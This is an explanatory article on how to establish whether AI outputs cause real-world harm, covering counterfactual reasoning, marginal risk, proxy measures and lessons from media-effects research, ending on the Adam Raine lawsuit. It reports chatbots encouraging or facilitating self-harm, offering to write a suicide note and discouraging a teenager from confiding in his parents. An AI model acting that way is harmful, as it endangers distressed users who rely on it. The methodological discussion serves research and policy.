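# How to show whether AI outputs cause real-world harm: study designs and the lessons of media-effects research

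## What it means for an output to cause harm, and compared with what

AI systems that generate text, images, speech and computer code now reach a large share of the public, and people have begun to blame them for deaths, delusions, fraud and attacks. Most of the accusations concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States turn to chatbots for mental health advice or support. The paper found no prospective research, which follows users forward in time, on how those conversations affect young people's suicide risk.

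Epidemiologists, economists and psychologists have spent decades developing ways to test claims that something causes harm, and media researchers have argued about the same methods in disputes over violent television and games. Public debate usually skips the first step in all of these methods, which is to state which thing causes which outcome, in whom, and compared with what alternative.

### One sentence, several claims

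The claim that a chatbot increases suicide can be about one person or a population. A family in court means that the chatbot caused their relative's death. PolitiFact, for example, reported on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide after intense emotional exchanges with ChatGPT, and whose family sued its maker, OpenAI. A health ministry would mean that more people die than would have died without the product. Neither claim implies the other. If a chatbot causes ten suicides and prevents fifteen others, deaths fall by five, but the ten families are still right that it caused their relatives' deaths.

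The sentence also doesn't specify how much of the chatbot's output is at issue. Zuromski and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who died after months of conversation with a chatbot, and a 16-year-old whose chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his parents and offered to write a suicide note. The offer of a note is a single output, whereas months of conversation are a prolonged exposure in which no single message has to have much effect.

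Researchers also need to distinguish harm caused by the model from harm caused by a missing safeguard. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports 69 user messages that expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. If the replies that encouraged or facilitated self-harm cause the damage, the problem is a missing safeguard, which a developer can fix. If the damage comes from an isolated person talking to a chatbot every night, better replies may change little. The percentages cannot show which explanation is right, because they describe the replies and not what happened to the people who read them.

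### The counterfactual, and groups that differ

A causal claim compares what happened to people after an exposure with the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same people without it. The exposure is the suspected cause, which may be an output, a product feature, access to a model, or a safeguard.

Statisticians express this through potential outcomes. For person *i*, let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome with the exposure and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it, with 1 for a suicide and 0 for none. The effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Nobody ever observes both terms, because the person either used the chatbot or did not. Researchers therefore fall back on averages over groups, and a plain comparison of users with non-users gives them this:

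*observed difference = average effect on users + (risk users would have run anyway − risk of non-users)*

Everything inside the brackets is bias, and it can be large. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on suicide, that 20% of its users and 5% of non-users are in a personal crisis, and that the yearly suicide risk is 100 per 100,000 for people in crisis and 5 per 100,000 for everyone else. Users then die by suicide at a rate of 24 per 100,000 and non-users at 9.75. The chatbot appears to multiply the suicide rate by about two and a half, but the whole difference arises because more of its users are in crisis.

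That is confounding, in which a third factor, here the crisis, influences both exposure and outcome. In reverse causation, the outcome, or an early stage of it, leads to the exposure. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) gives good reason to expect this with chatbots. Its researchers analysed Reddit posts and surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems, who most often turned to AI because of the drawbacks they saw in opening up to another person, and less often because they couldn't get care. Respondents who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year also reported more chatbot behaviour that facilitated harm. This pattern would appear if chatbots made people suicidal, but also if suicidal people raised the subject more often and therefore received more of the harmful replies.

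Trends over time can lead to the same mistake. In *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, a news analysis for the medical journal *BMJ*, Stokel-Walker (2025) cites English health service figures showing that the share of people aged 16 to 64 with a common mental health condition rose from 15.5% in 1993 to 22.6% in 2024. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The rest of the headline helpfully includes the counterfactual question, "what happens if we turn the chatbots off?"

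Other headlines are less careful. Harrison Dupré's article for the news site Futurism, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (2026), covered a review of existing research. The headline describes chatbots as "causing" serious psychological harms, but the article describes extensive use as "linked" to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) is more restrained. Researchers collected 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had damaged their own or a relative's or friend's mental health. Four of the reports described a suicide. The researchers called the result "preliminary signal detection" and said it was not evidence of causality, since the reports were unverified and came from people who had set out to report harm.

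### How large an effect is

The risk ratio divides the risk with the exposure by the risk without it, and the absolute difference subtracts the second from the first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why the absolute difference matters by noting that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. A risk ratio of only 1.1 for suicide, applied to a rate of about 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly that of the United States, means 140 additional deaths a year among ten million users. The same ratio applied to a cause of death a thousand times rarer means one additional death every seven years.

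Studies that use questionnaires or laboratory scores usually report r or d instead. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. If hours of chatbot use and loneliness correlate at r = 0.1, they share 1% of their variation. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. If d = 0.2, the average user scores a fifth of a standard deviation higher than the average non-user. When the two groups are the same size, r = 0.1 and d = 0.2 indicate associations of about the same strength.

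Many researchers dismiss effects of this size, while others reply that small shifts matter at the extremes. Under some assumptions, the arithmetic supports the reply. If scores follow a bell curve and exposure raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average rises from 0.13% to 0.26%. But the argument depends on exposure shifting all users equally and on extreme scores being related to extreme acts, and a published d doesn't show either.

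Whether researchers find an effect also depends on how many tests they run. If they test three outcomes at three points in time, they have nine chances of a false positive. If the chatbot has no effect and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold is 37%. Preregistration, which means recording hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results, lets readers check whether the reported outcome was the one chosen in advance.

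### What a study can fail to be valid for

A study can produce a precise number and still answer the wrong question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts a long-standing social-science scheme that distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- **Construct validity** is whether a study measures what it says it measures. Many chatbot tests count a crisis-line number in the reply as a safe response, yet Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, none of whom reported calling a crisis line on the chatbot's referral.
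- **Internal validity** is whether the study isolates the cause. If people in the group without AI quietly open a chatbot on their phones, the measured gap between the groups shrinks.
- **External validity** is whether the result applies beyond its own setting. Students who play the part of attackers in an experiment lack an attacker's motives.
- **Statistical conclusion validity** is whether the numbers can bear the conclusion. A trial with fifty participants that finds no difference in suicide attempts has shown almost nothing, because it had so little statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists.

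The potential outcome "with the exposure" assumes one stable exposure, but AI developers change their models without notice. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run experiments on how AI access affects human performance. One had seen a model start refusing requests that it had answered during the study's design phase. Participants who start in March may in effect receive a different treatment from those who start in May, under the same name.

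### Three routes from output to harm

People who argue about "AI harm" often have different mechanisms in mind, and evidence about one mechanism rarely transfers to another.

**The output changes the user.** Someone comes to believe, feel or want something they otherwise would not have. Stokel-Walker describes Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old with no history of mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in conversation with chatbots and became convinced that he had discovered a formula that could power a levitation beam. The counterfactual question is whether he would have developed this delusion without the conversations.

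**The output helps a user who already intends harm.** A would-be attacker might want help with a pathogen, or a hacker might want to find a flaw in software. Because the intention came before the output, the comparison is with what the user could have achieved using other tools.

**The output reaches third parties through deception or abuse.** For example, a scammer uses a cloned voice to ask a grandmother for money, or a classmate circulates a fake nude photograph. The victim hears the output or appears in it, and may never have used an AI system. The relevant comparison is with how many people the offender would have reached by older means, and how convincingly.

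Knowing who was harmed does not establish which route the harm took. Stein-Erik Soelberg allegedly killed his mother and then himself after a paranoid spiral involving chatbots. If the allegation is right, the harm came through a change in Soelberg, even though his mother was also a victim. Conversely, when someone who has already decided on suicide asks a chatbot about means, the case belongs under equipping. The defence that "he would have done it anyway" can mean that the person would have had the same intention or that he would have found the same means, and different evidence bears on each claim.

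### Writing the estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study tries to estimate: which exposure, compared with what, on which outcome, in whom, over what time. Specifying it means that researchers who disagree about the answer are disagreeing about a fact. To test the claim "This chatbot increases suicide", for example, a study could estimate how much the probability of a hospital-treated suicide attempt within twelve months would differ, among adults aged 18 to 25 who open an account this year, if all of them received the chatbot as sold rather than with a safeguard that ends conversations about suicide and connects the user to a person.

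The estimated harm from an output depends on what it is compared with. In this invented example, 12% of motivated beginners complete a harmful task with the new model. The figures below give the share who complete it with each other kind of help.

| Comparison | Succeed with the alternative | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2% | +10 points |
| Search engine | 8% | +4 points |
| Developer's older model | 10% | +2 points |
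| Freely downloadable model | 11% | +1 point |

All four effects are correct, so a critic can truthfully quote the top row and a company the bottom one. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that an effect is "always relative to something", giving the example that programmers already had autocomplete before the programming assistant Copilot. The choice of comparison also determines what control groups receive in uplift trials, which measure how far AI increases people's ability to do a harmful task.

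The right comparison depends on the decision. A parliament that wants to know how much danger AI has added to the world should look at the top two rows. A company deciding whether to withhold one model needs the bottom two, because withholding it leaves everything else in place.

### Marginal risk and the baseline that moves

In AI policy, the term for this kind of comparison is marginal risk, the harm that an AI system adds to what would occur with existing technology. Regulators in nuclear energy and transport used the idea earlier. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the version that AI researchers now cite. The paper is about models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, anyone can download. Critics had warned that such models could explain how to make dangerous pathogens, and defenders had replied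 that the same explanations were on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps, which can be illustrated with email fraud. The analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes how much of this fraud exists without open models and which defences already work against it. A spam filter, for instance, may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. After establishing this baseline, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

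They reached different conclusions in their two worked examples. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024 and needs redoing as models improve. They judged the added risk from sexualised images of real people to be considerable, even though Photoshop had existed for decades and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images. This was because open models could learn a particular person's likeness, non-experts could operate them, and many of them ran on a phone. A comparison with earlier tools should therefore cover cost, skill and scale, as well as whether the harm was already possible.

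Kapoor and colleagues conceded that the framework gives no way to weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies and past cases, and then estimates what the models add. This approach is also limited, because scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system have no history without AI on which to base the first estimate.

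The most serious objection is that the baseline rises with each release. If each of the next five models adds two percentage points to the success rate in the table, the rate climbs from 12% to 22%, yet each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little to what people already have. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern that total risk could climb unnoticed, and adds that some developers compare their models with human performance instead.

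Competition makes this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if each company also counts the models it expects from its rivals, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

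Testing causes by removing one at a time can make each look unimportant, even when together they brought about the event. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and with one developer removed it is still 96%. Each developer can therefore say that it adds about three percentage points to the risk. Williams and colleagues give a legal example in which a worker passes through five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer. No mine owner could have saved the worker by taking precautions alone, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

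Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) abandoned an earlier commitment to bring the absolute risk of the company's own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones do not, the careless ones will set the pace of development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a fixed historical standard could disadvantage developers whose rivals accept weaker safeguards, but grants that a moving standard invites "risk creep". Anthropic still promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even where its marginal share of the risk is small. For one weapons threshold, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

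This argument is strongest for misuse, but even there it depends on conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt: attackers must know which rival model has weaker safeguards, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. The argument is weak when the output changes the user. A teenager in distress uses the chatbot already on their phone rather than looking for the one with the weakest safeguards, so a company that relaxes its safeguards exposes its own users to harm, whatever its competitors offer.

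The timing of the comparison also matters. Developers can withdraw a model they host themselves, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that nobody can recall downloadable weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still uses marginal risk to guide how much testing a release needs, but warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm the model will eventually cause, because users may later remove its protections through further training.

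These objections are good reasons not to report only the comparison that makes the AI look good, but they don't refute the comparison itself. A study can answer both the public's question and the developer's by reporting its result against a fixed pre-AI baseline and against the best current alternative.

### What the content does and what the product does

The gross effect of an output is what it does to the people who receive it. The net effect of a product also includes everything else the product changes, such as the activities it displaces and the good it does. A chatbot's worst replies may push some users towards suicide while the product as a whole leaves the suicide rate unchanged or lowers it.

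There is also evidence of benefits, but it has the same weaknesses as the evidence for harm. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) cites users who reported greater happiness and fewer suicidal thoughts, as well as studies in which heavy users were lonelier and more isolated. Self-reports lack a comparison group, whether users describe benefits or harm.

It is harder to establish what chatbots displace, and whether they cause harm depends heavily on the answer. Roman Raczka, president of the British Psychological Society, told Stokel-Walker that AI should not replace the human support essential to mental healthcare, which assumes that the alternative is a human helper. Laura Vowels, a psychologist at the University of Roehampton, pointed to stretched services and to waits of two years, a long time in the life of a 12-year-old. If most users confide in a chatbot because telling a person feels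 too hard, as *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* suggests, the alternative for many of them may be telling no one. Cutting off access could help the users who would otherwise have called a friend and hurt those who would have stayed silent. The average effect across both groups could then be near zero, even though each group was affected.

Displacement can also work through time alone, as when a violent film keeps its audience in a cinema for the evening.

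The effect to estimate depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to remove a type of reply needs to know its gross effect compared with a better reply. A decision about banning chatbots for minors depends on the net effect, which also counts the activities that chatbot use displaces and the benefits that a ban would remove. In much of the public argument, one side cites gross harms and the other cites net benefits, as if they were answering the same question.

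### Seventy years of the same argument

In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, based largely on cases of young patients who read them. Most American children read comics, so these cases could not show that comics caused delinquency without a comparison group, and Wertham had none. Comic book publishers adopted a censorship code that year. Decades later, the historian Carol Tilley examined Wertham's papers and found that he had altered and embellished his evidence.

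Researchers used better methods to study television, including laboratory experiments and studies that followed children for years. In 1972 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General found tentative signs that televised violence made some children more aggressive. The dispute later extended to video games. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, and the majority held that the research showed correlation at best. Four years later a task force of the American Psychological Association concluded that violent games increase aggression, but found too little research to say whether they lead to criminal violence.

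AI can answer its users, remember earlier conversations and help with plans, which a comic cannot do, so the findings of media-effects research do not carry over to it. But the lessons from that field's mistakes still apply, because the mistakes came from the research designs rather than the medium. Researchers relied on cases without a comparison group, read associations as causes, and argued about averages when the fear was about a few extreme acts. The most serious problem was the gap between what they could measure, such as how loud a blast of noise one student would give another, and the violence that worried everyone else.

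## Choosing what to measure: lessons from laboratory tests of aggression

The Competitive Reaction Time Task, the most common laboratory test of aggressive behaviour in adults, measures aggression by the noise blasts participants give an opponent. Experimenters cannot let participants hurt each other, so they use the blasts as a proxy, a measured outcome that stands in for the harm. Studies of AI also depend on proxies, such as refusal rates, benchmark scores and mood questionnaires. Decades of argument over the noise-blast task have focused on two problems that these measures share: researchers can score the same behaviour in many ways, and the score may be only weakly related to the harm.

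### How the noise-blast task works

The original version, from 1967, used electric shocks. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) describes a modern version that uses noise instead.

1. The experimenter tells the participant that they will compete with another person in a test of reaction speed. The other person does not exist.
2. Before each round, the participant sets the volume and duration of a noise that the opponent will hear on losing. Both sliders run from 0 to 10, and the top settings give 100 decibels for five seconds.
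3. The participant clicks on a rectangle as soon as it turns from yellow to red.
4. The computer announces a win or a loss, following a sequence that the researchers fixed beforehand. After a loss, the participant hears a blast that the opponent supposedly chose.
5. After 25 or 30 rounds, the researchers convert the participant's settings into an aggression score.

In a typical media experiment, participants play either a violent or a non-violent game. If those who played the violent one then choose louder or longer blasts of noise, the researchers conclude that the game made them more aggressive.

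Psychologists commonly define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid it. In *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, McCarthy and Elson (2018) accept that exposing someone to a mildly unpleasant noise can meet this definition, but they argue that the least harmful act everyone would recognise as aggression is probably also the most harmful act a laboratory may allow.

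Participants may also choose a loud blast to put the opponent off, since the task is a competition, or to retaliate. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014) examined three of their own experiments in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*. In two of them, the fake opponent's previous setting explained between 30% and 40% of the variation in participants' choices, so the scores partly reflected how the researchers had programmed the opponent.

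### Many scores from the same data

Elson and colleagues counted at least 13 published ways of calculating the aggression score. Some researchers averaged the volume over all rounds, and others averaged the duration. Some multiplied the two, sometimes after taking the square root or logarithm of the duration. Others used only the first round, or counted how often a participant chose a volume of 8 or more.

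The team then applied these methods to the three experiments. In the largest, 214 students played a role-playing game with or without violence, and none of the 13 scores showed a significant difference. The p-values, which give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the game had no effect, ranged from 0.07 to 0.93. In the second, 84 people played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Two of the 13 scores showed a significant effect, and standardised effect sizes ranged from 0 to 0.39. In the third, 76 people won or lost a football game. The task in this experiment let participants set only the duration, so only six scores applied, and one showed a significant effect.

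In the shooting game, players of the violent version chose very loud settings more often, but they also chose very quiet ones more often, and the two cancelled out in the average. Using data from the same 84 people, a researcher who counted loud blasts could report that violent games increase aggression, one who counted quiet blasts could report that they reduce it, and one who used the average would find no effect.

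According to Lobbestael and colleagues, Elson later counted 157 scoring methods in 130 publications, most of them used only once. Researchers who choose a method after seeing the data have many chances to get a false positive, just as they would if they tested many outcomes. Flexible scoring may also partly explain why better-designed studies of violent games tend to find smaller effects.

Defenders of the task reply that flexibility is useful. A researcher interested in unprovoked aggression has good reason to look at the first round, before the opponent has done anything, while one interested in retaliation needs the later rounds. They add that there is little evidence of misuse and that preregistration can guard against it. *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* (2019) gives them some support. It reanalysed data from 600 people and found that different scores had fairly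 similar relationships with personality traits such as psychopathy.

That finding is reassuring for research that uses the task to compare personalities. It is less so for media experiments, where the expected effect is small and a different scoring method can change whether a result is statistically significant, as it did with the shooting game. Preregistration stops researchers from picking the most convenient score afterwards, but as Lobbestael and colleagues point out, it does not establish which score is right. In their data from 423 people, settings chosen before the first unpleasant blast formed one cluster and settings chosen after it formed another, so they recommend averaging the two sets of rounds separately.

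### Whether noise blasts predict violence

Even a standard score would not show whether the blasts are related to violence. In *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test*, Ferguson and Rueda (2009) gave the task to 103 students and asked them about violent crimes they had committed and assaults on their partners. The correlation between blast volume and violent crime was −0.05, and between volume and partner assault 0.13. The correlations for blast duration were no better. Ferguson and Rueda had set 0.40 as the lowest correlation they would accept as evidence of validity.

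The study included only 103 people, so its correlation of −0.05 is compatible with true values from about −0.24 to 0.14. This is evidence against a strong link with violent crime, but it cannot exclude a weak one. Students who commit violent crimes also may not admit it.

Other evidence is more favourable to the task. Lobbestael and colleagues cite studies in which scores rose after provocation or alcohol and correlated with participants' reports of recent aggressive acts. *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm* describes two preregistered studies, with 177 and 167 participants, in which a standardised version agreed with other laboratory measures of aggression. The evidence that it reflected behaviour outside the laboratory was mixed.

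Some psychologists defend the noise-blast task by noting that people with aggressive personalities choose louder blasts. Elson and colleagues repeat an older rebuttal, that two behaviours can share a cause without one being a measure of the other. For example, hot weather makes people drink more water outside the laboratory and judge others more harshly inside it, but drinking water is not a form of harsh judgement.

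The experiments can therefore support a claim about mild hostility in a competitive game. To extend that claim to assault or murder, researchers would need evidence that whatever changes the noise settings also changes violence.

### When a proxy can replace the outcome

Medical researchers also use proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints, when the outcome that matters is too rare or too slow to measure. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a successful example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials have amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure only has to show that the drug lowers it.

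The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic standard in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain it, a test for an effect on the proxy must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The main criterion is that the proxy captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. If Z is the treatment, S the proxy and Y the outcome, then

*P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)*

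In words, once we know someone's proxy value, learning whether they received the treatment tells us nothing more about their risk.

A treatment can improve a proxy and still worsen the outcome that matters, as some drugs for irregular heartbeats did. Patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A randomised trial then enrolled patients in whom the drugs did suppress them. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reported that 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the risk of death.

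The same thing could happen with a chatbot. In an invented example, a company randomly gives 10,000 users its old chatbot and another 10,000 a warmer one. It measures low mood after a month and suicide attempts after a year.

| Mood after a month | Old chatbot | Warmer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 users, 40 attempts (1%) | 2,000 users, 40 attempts (2%) |
| Not low | 6,000 users, 12 attempts (0.2%) | 8,000 users, 32 attempts (0.4%) |
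| All users | 52 attempts | 72 attempts |

The warmer chatbot halves the number of users in low mood, and in both groups these users have five times the risk of an attempt. Someone who looked only at mood and applied the old risks would predict that attempts fall from 52 to 36. Instead, they rise to 72 because the warmer chatbot also leads people to withdraw from their friends, which doubles the risk at every level of mood. Prentice's criterion fails because users in the same mood have different risks depending on their chatbot.

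Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out: better proxy values go with better outcomes, the treatment improves the proxy, and among people with the same proxy value the treatment doesn't worsen the outcome. The chatbot meets the first two, which are the ones most studies check.

A stronger correlation would not solve the problem. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that the paradox can occur even when proxy and outcome correlate perfectly. Suppose each person's long-term wellbeing equals their mood score, minus two points if they use the new chatbot. Mood and wellbeing then have a correlation of 1 among users and among non-users. If the chatbot raises mood by one point, it still lowers wellbeing by one point.

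Prentice's criterion is also hard to use, because a study can show that a proxy misses part of a treatment's effect but can never prove that it captures all of it. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) makes this point and recommends three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. Could the treatment harm people by a route that bypasses the proxy, as the withdrawal from friends does? Could a third factor, such as unemployment, explain why low mood and suicide attempts go together? Could the treatment improve the proxy in one group of people while the proxy affects the outcome in another? For example, a chatbot could cheer up people who are mildly bored and do nothing for those in a crisis.

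Where many trials exist, researchers can test a proxy more directly by checking whether treatments with larger effects on the proxy also have larger effects on the outcome. Weir and Taylor distinguish this trial-level evidence from individual-level evidence, which shows that people with worse proxy values have worse outcomes. Predicting what a new exposure will do requires trial-level evidence. Ferguson and Rueda's correlations were at the individual level, so even a high one wouldn't have shown that a game which raises noise settings also raises violence.

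### The proxies used for AI

Each of the common AI measures depends on an assumption that someone could test.

| Measure | Assumed link to harm | Study that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Models that do better on test questions give people more effective help | Give participants different models and see whether the scores predict what they achieve |
| Refusal rate | People whom the model refuses give up | Vary the strictness of refusals at random on a harmless stand-in task and count who finishes it anyway |
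| Expert grade of a written plan | A plan that experts rate highly would work in the hands of its author | Have people carry out graded plans for harmless tasks of similar difficulty |
| Flagged conversations | Flags rise and fall with users' actual risk | Vary a safeguard at random and link consenting users' chats to hospital records |
| Self-reported mood | An improvement in mood now prevents harm later | Compare effects on mood with effects on suicide attempts across several long trials |
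| Stated intentions | People do what they say, and the exposure does not change how openly they say it | Record intentions in both groups, then follow what people do |

**Benchmark scores** are cheap and repeatable, so they are the default measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that nearly every paper had a weakness in how it established what its test measured. The clearest comparison with real use comes from medicine. According to *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Alaa and colleagues found that high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A similar gap exists between biology benchmark results and what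 people achieve in a laboratory.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes using data from past human trials to work out how changes in benchmark scores translate into changes in misuse uplift. This would be a trial-level test of the proxy. It requires trials of many models, and few good trials exist. The relationship could also stop holding if developers train models to do well on those benchmarks.

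A refusal rate, like the noise-blast score, may combine several things in one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several underlying dimensions predicted models' responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, far better than a single tendency to refuse did. On three other tests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which leaves little room to tell models apart.

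A refusal rate also doesn't account for how often people make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found similar refusal rates across types of harm, but differences appeared when it multiplied the share of requests that models answered by how common each type is in real use. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests, a category with a million requests a month produces 10,000 answers, and one with a hundred produces a single answer.

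Rare failures are even harder to measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that public benchmarks are about a thousand times too small for rare harms. A model that passes all 520 prompts in a test could still, at 95% confidence, fail on almost 0.6% of such prompts, or nearly 6,000 per million. Even that estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people send.

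**Expert grades** come closer to measuring harm, because a specialist can spot an error that would ruin a plan. But graders judge a document, and a person who follows it also has to obtain materials, notice mistakes and recover from them. Vaccaro and colleagues add that specialists disagree about how dangerous AI assistance is in biology. They suggest that before anyone relies on a safe stand-in task, results on it should explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, a modest threshold that could leave up to three quarters unexplained.

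**Flagged conversations** come from real users, but the count depends on the detector. If 100 of every 100,000 conversations involve a suicidal user, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 1,089 flags, of which about 8% are correct. A small adjustment to the detector could change the count more than a real change in users' wellbeing would. A safeguard might also lead users to hide suicidal thoughts, so that flags fall while the risk stays the same.

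Self-reported mood and stated intentions share this weakness, because an exposure can change what people report without changing what they do. Participants know whether they have been talking to a chatbot and may give the answer they think the researchers want. A chatbot that makes it easier to talk about suicide could lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts even if the number of attempts stays the same or falls. In misuse studies, stated intentions probably understate the risk, because someone planning an attack has good reason to deny it.

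### Choosing one outcome and fixing its score

Researchers can start by listing every outcome they could measure and ranking each by how close it is to the harm, how often it occurs, and how much freedom it leaves in scoring. These criteria conflict. The table applies them to a trial of a chatbot safeguard intended to prevent suicide. It assumes yearly rates of 14 suicides and 500 hospital-treated attempts per 100,000 people, and a safeguard that cuts both by a fifth and improves mood by d = 0.2. The third column shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

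| Outcome | Closeness to harm | People per group | Freedom in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | The harm itself | 2.5 million | Little, if a death register supplies the data |
| Hospital-treated attempt | A serious harm in its own right | 70,000 | Some, in deciding which injuries count |
| Mood questionnaire | Distant | 400 | A great deal, in the choice of scale, cut-off and date |

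Here the attempt is the best outcome to measure for a company with millions of users, which could easily assign 140,000 of them at random. Obtaining their consent and hospital records would be difficult. A university team with funds for 800 participants can study only mood, and should present its result as a finding about mood.

The next step is to define the chosen outcome so tightly that two analysts working separately would calculate the same number. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, provide a template with five parts, which the safeguard trial could fill in like this:

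- **Domain:** suicide attempts.
- **Measurement:** hospital records with diagnostic codes from a published list.
- **Metric:** whether the person had at least one attempt.
- **Aggregation:** the percentage of each group with an attempt.
- **Time point:** twelve months after assignment.

The researchers preregister this as their single primary outcome, together with rules for excluding participants and handling missing records. They can write the analysis code in advance and run it on made-up data, which exposes any choices they have forgotten to settle. They put other reasonable ways of scoring the outcome on a second list and publish the results of all of them.

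If a trial must use a proxy as its primary outcome, Manyara and colleagues advise recording the real outcome too, even when the trial is too small to detect an effect on it. In the invented chatbot trial, the rise from 52 attempts to 72 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance, even with 20,000 participants. Combining the results of several such trials could show whether chatbots that improve mood also prevent suicide attempts.

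## What individual cases, lawsuits and usage counts can show

Without trials of that size, the public argument about chatbots rests mostly on individual cases. Many of these cases include a dated transcript of what the person and the chatbot wrote to each other, which the disputes over comics and television lacked. The transcripts make it much easier to establish what happened, but they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

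### What chat logs establish

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, Raine mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and 377 messages were flagged (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

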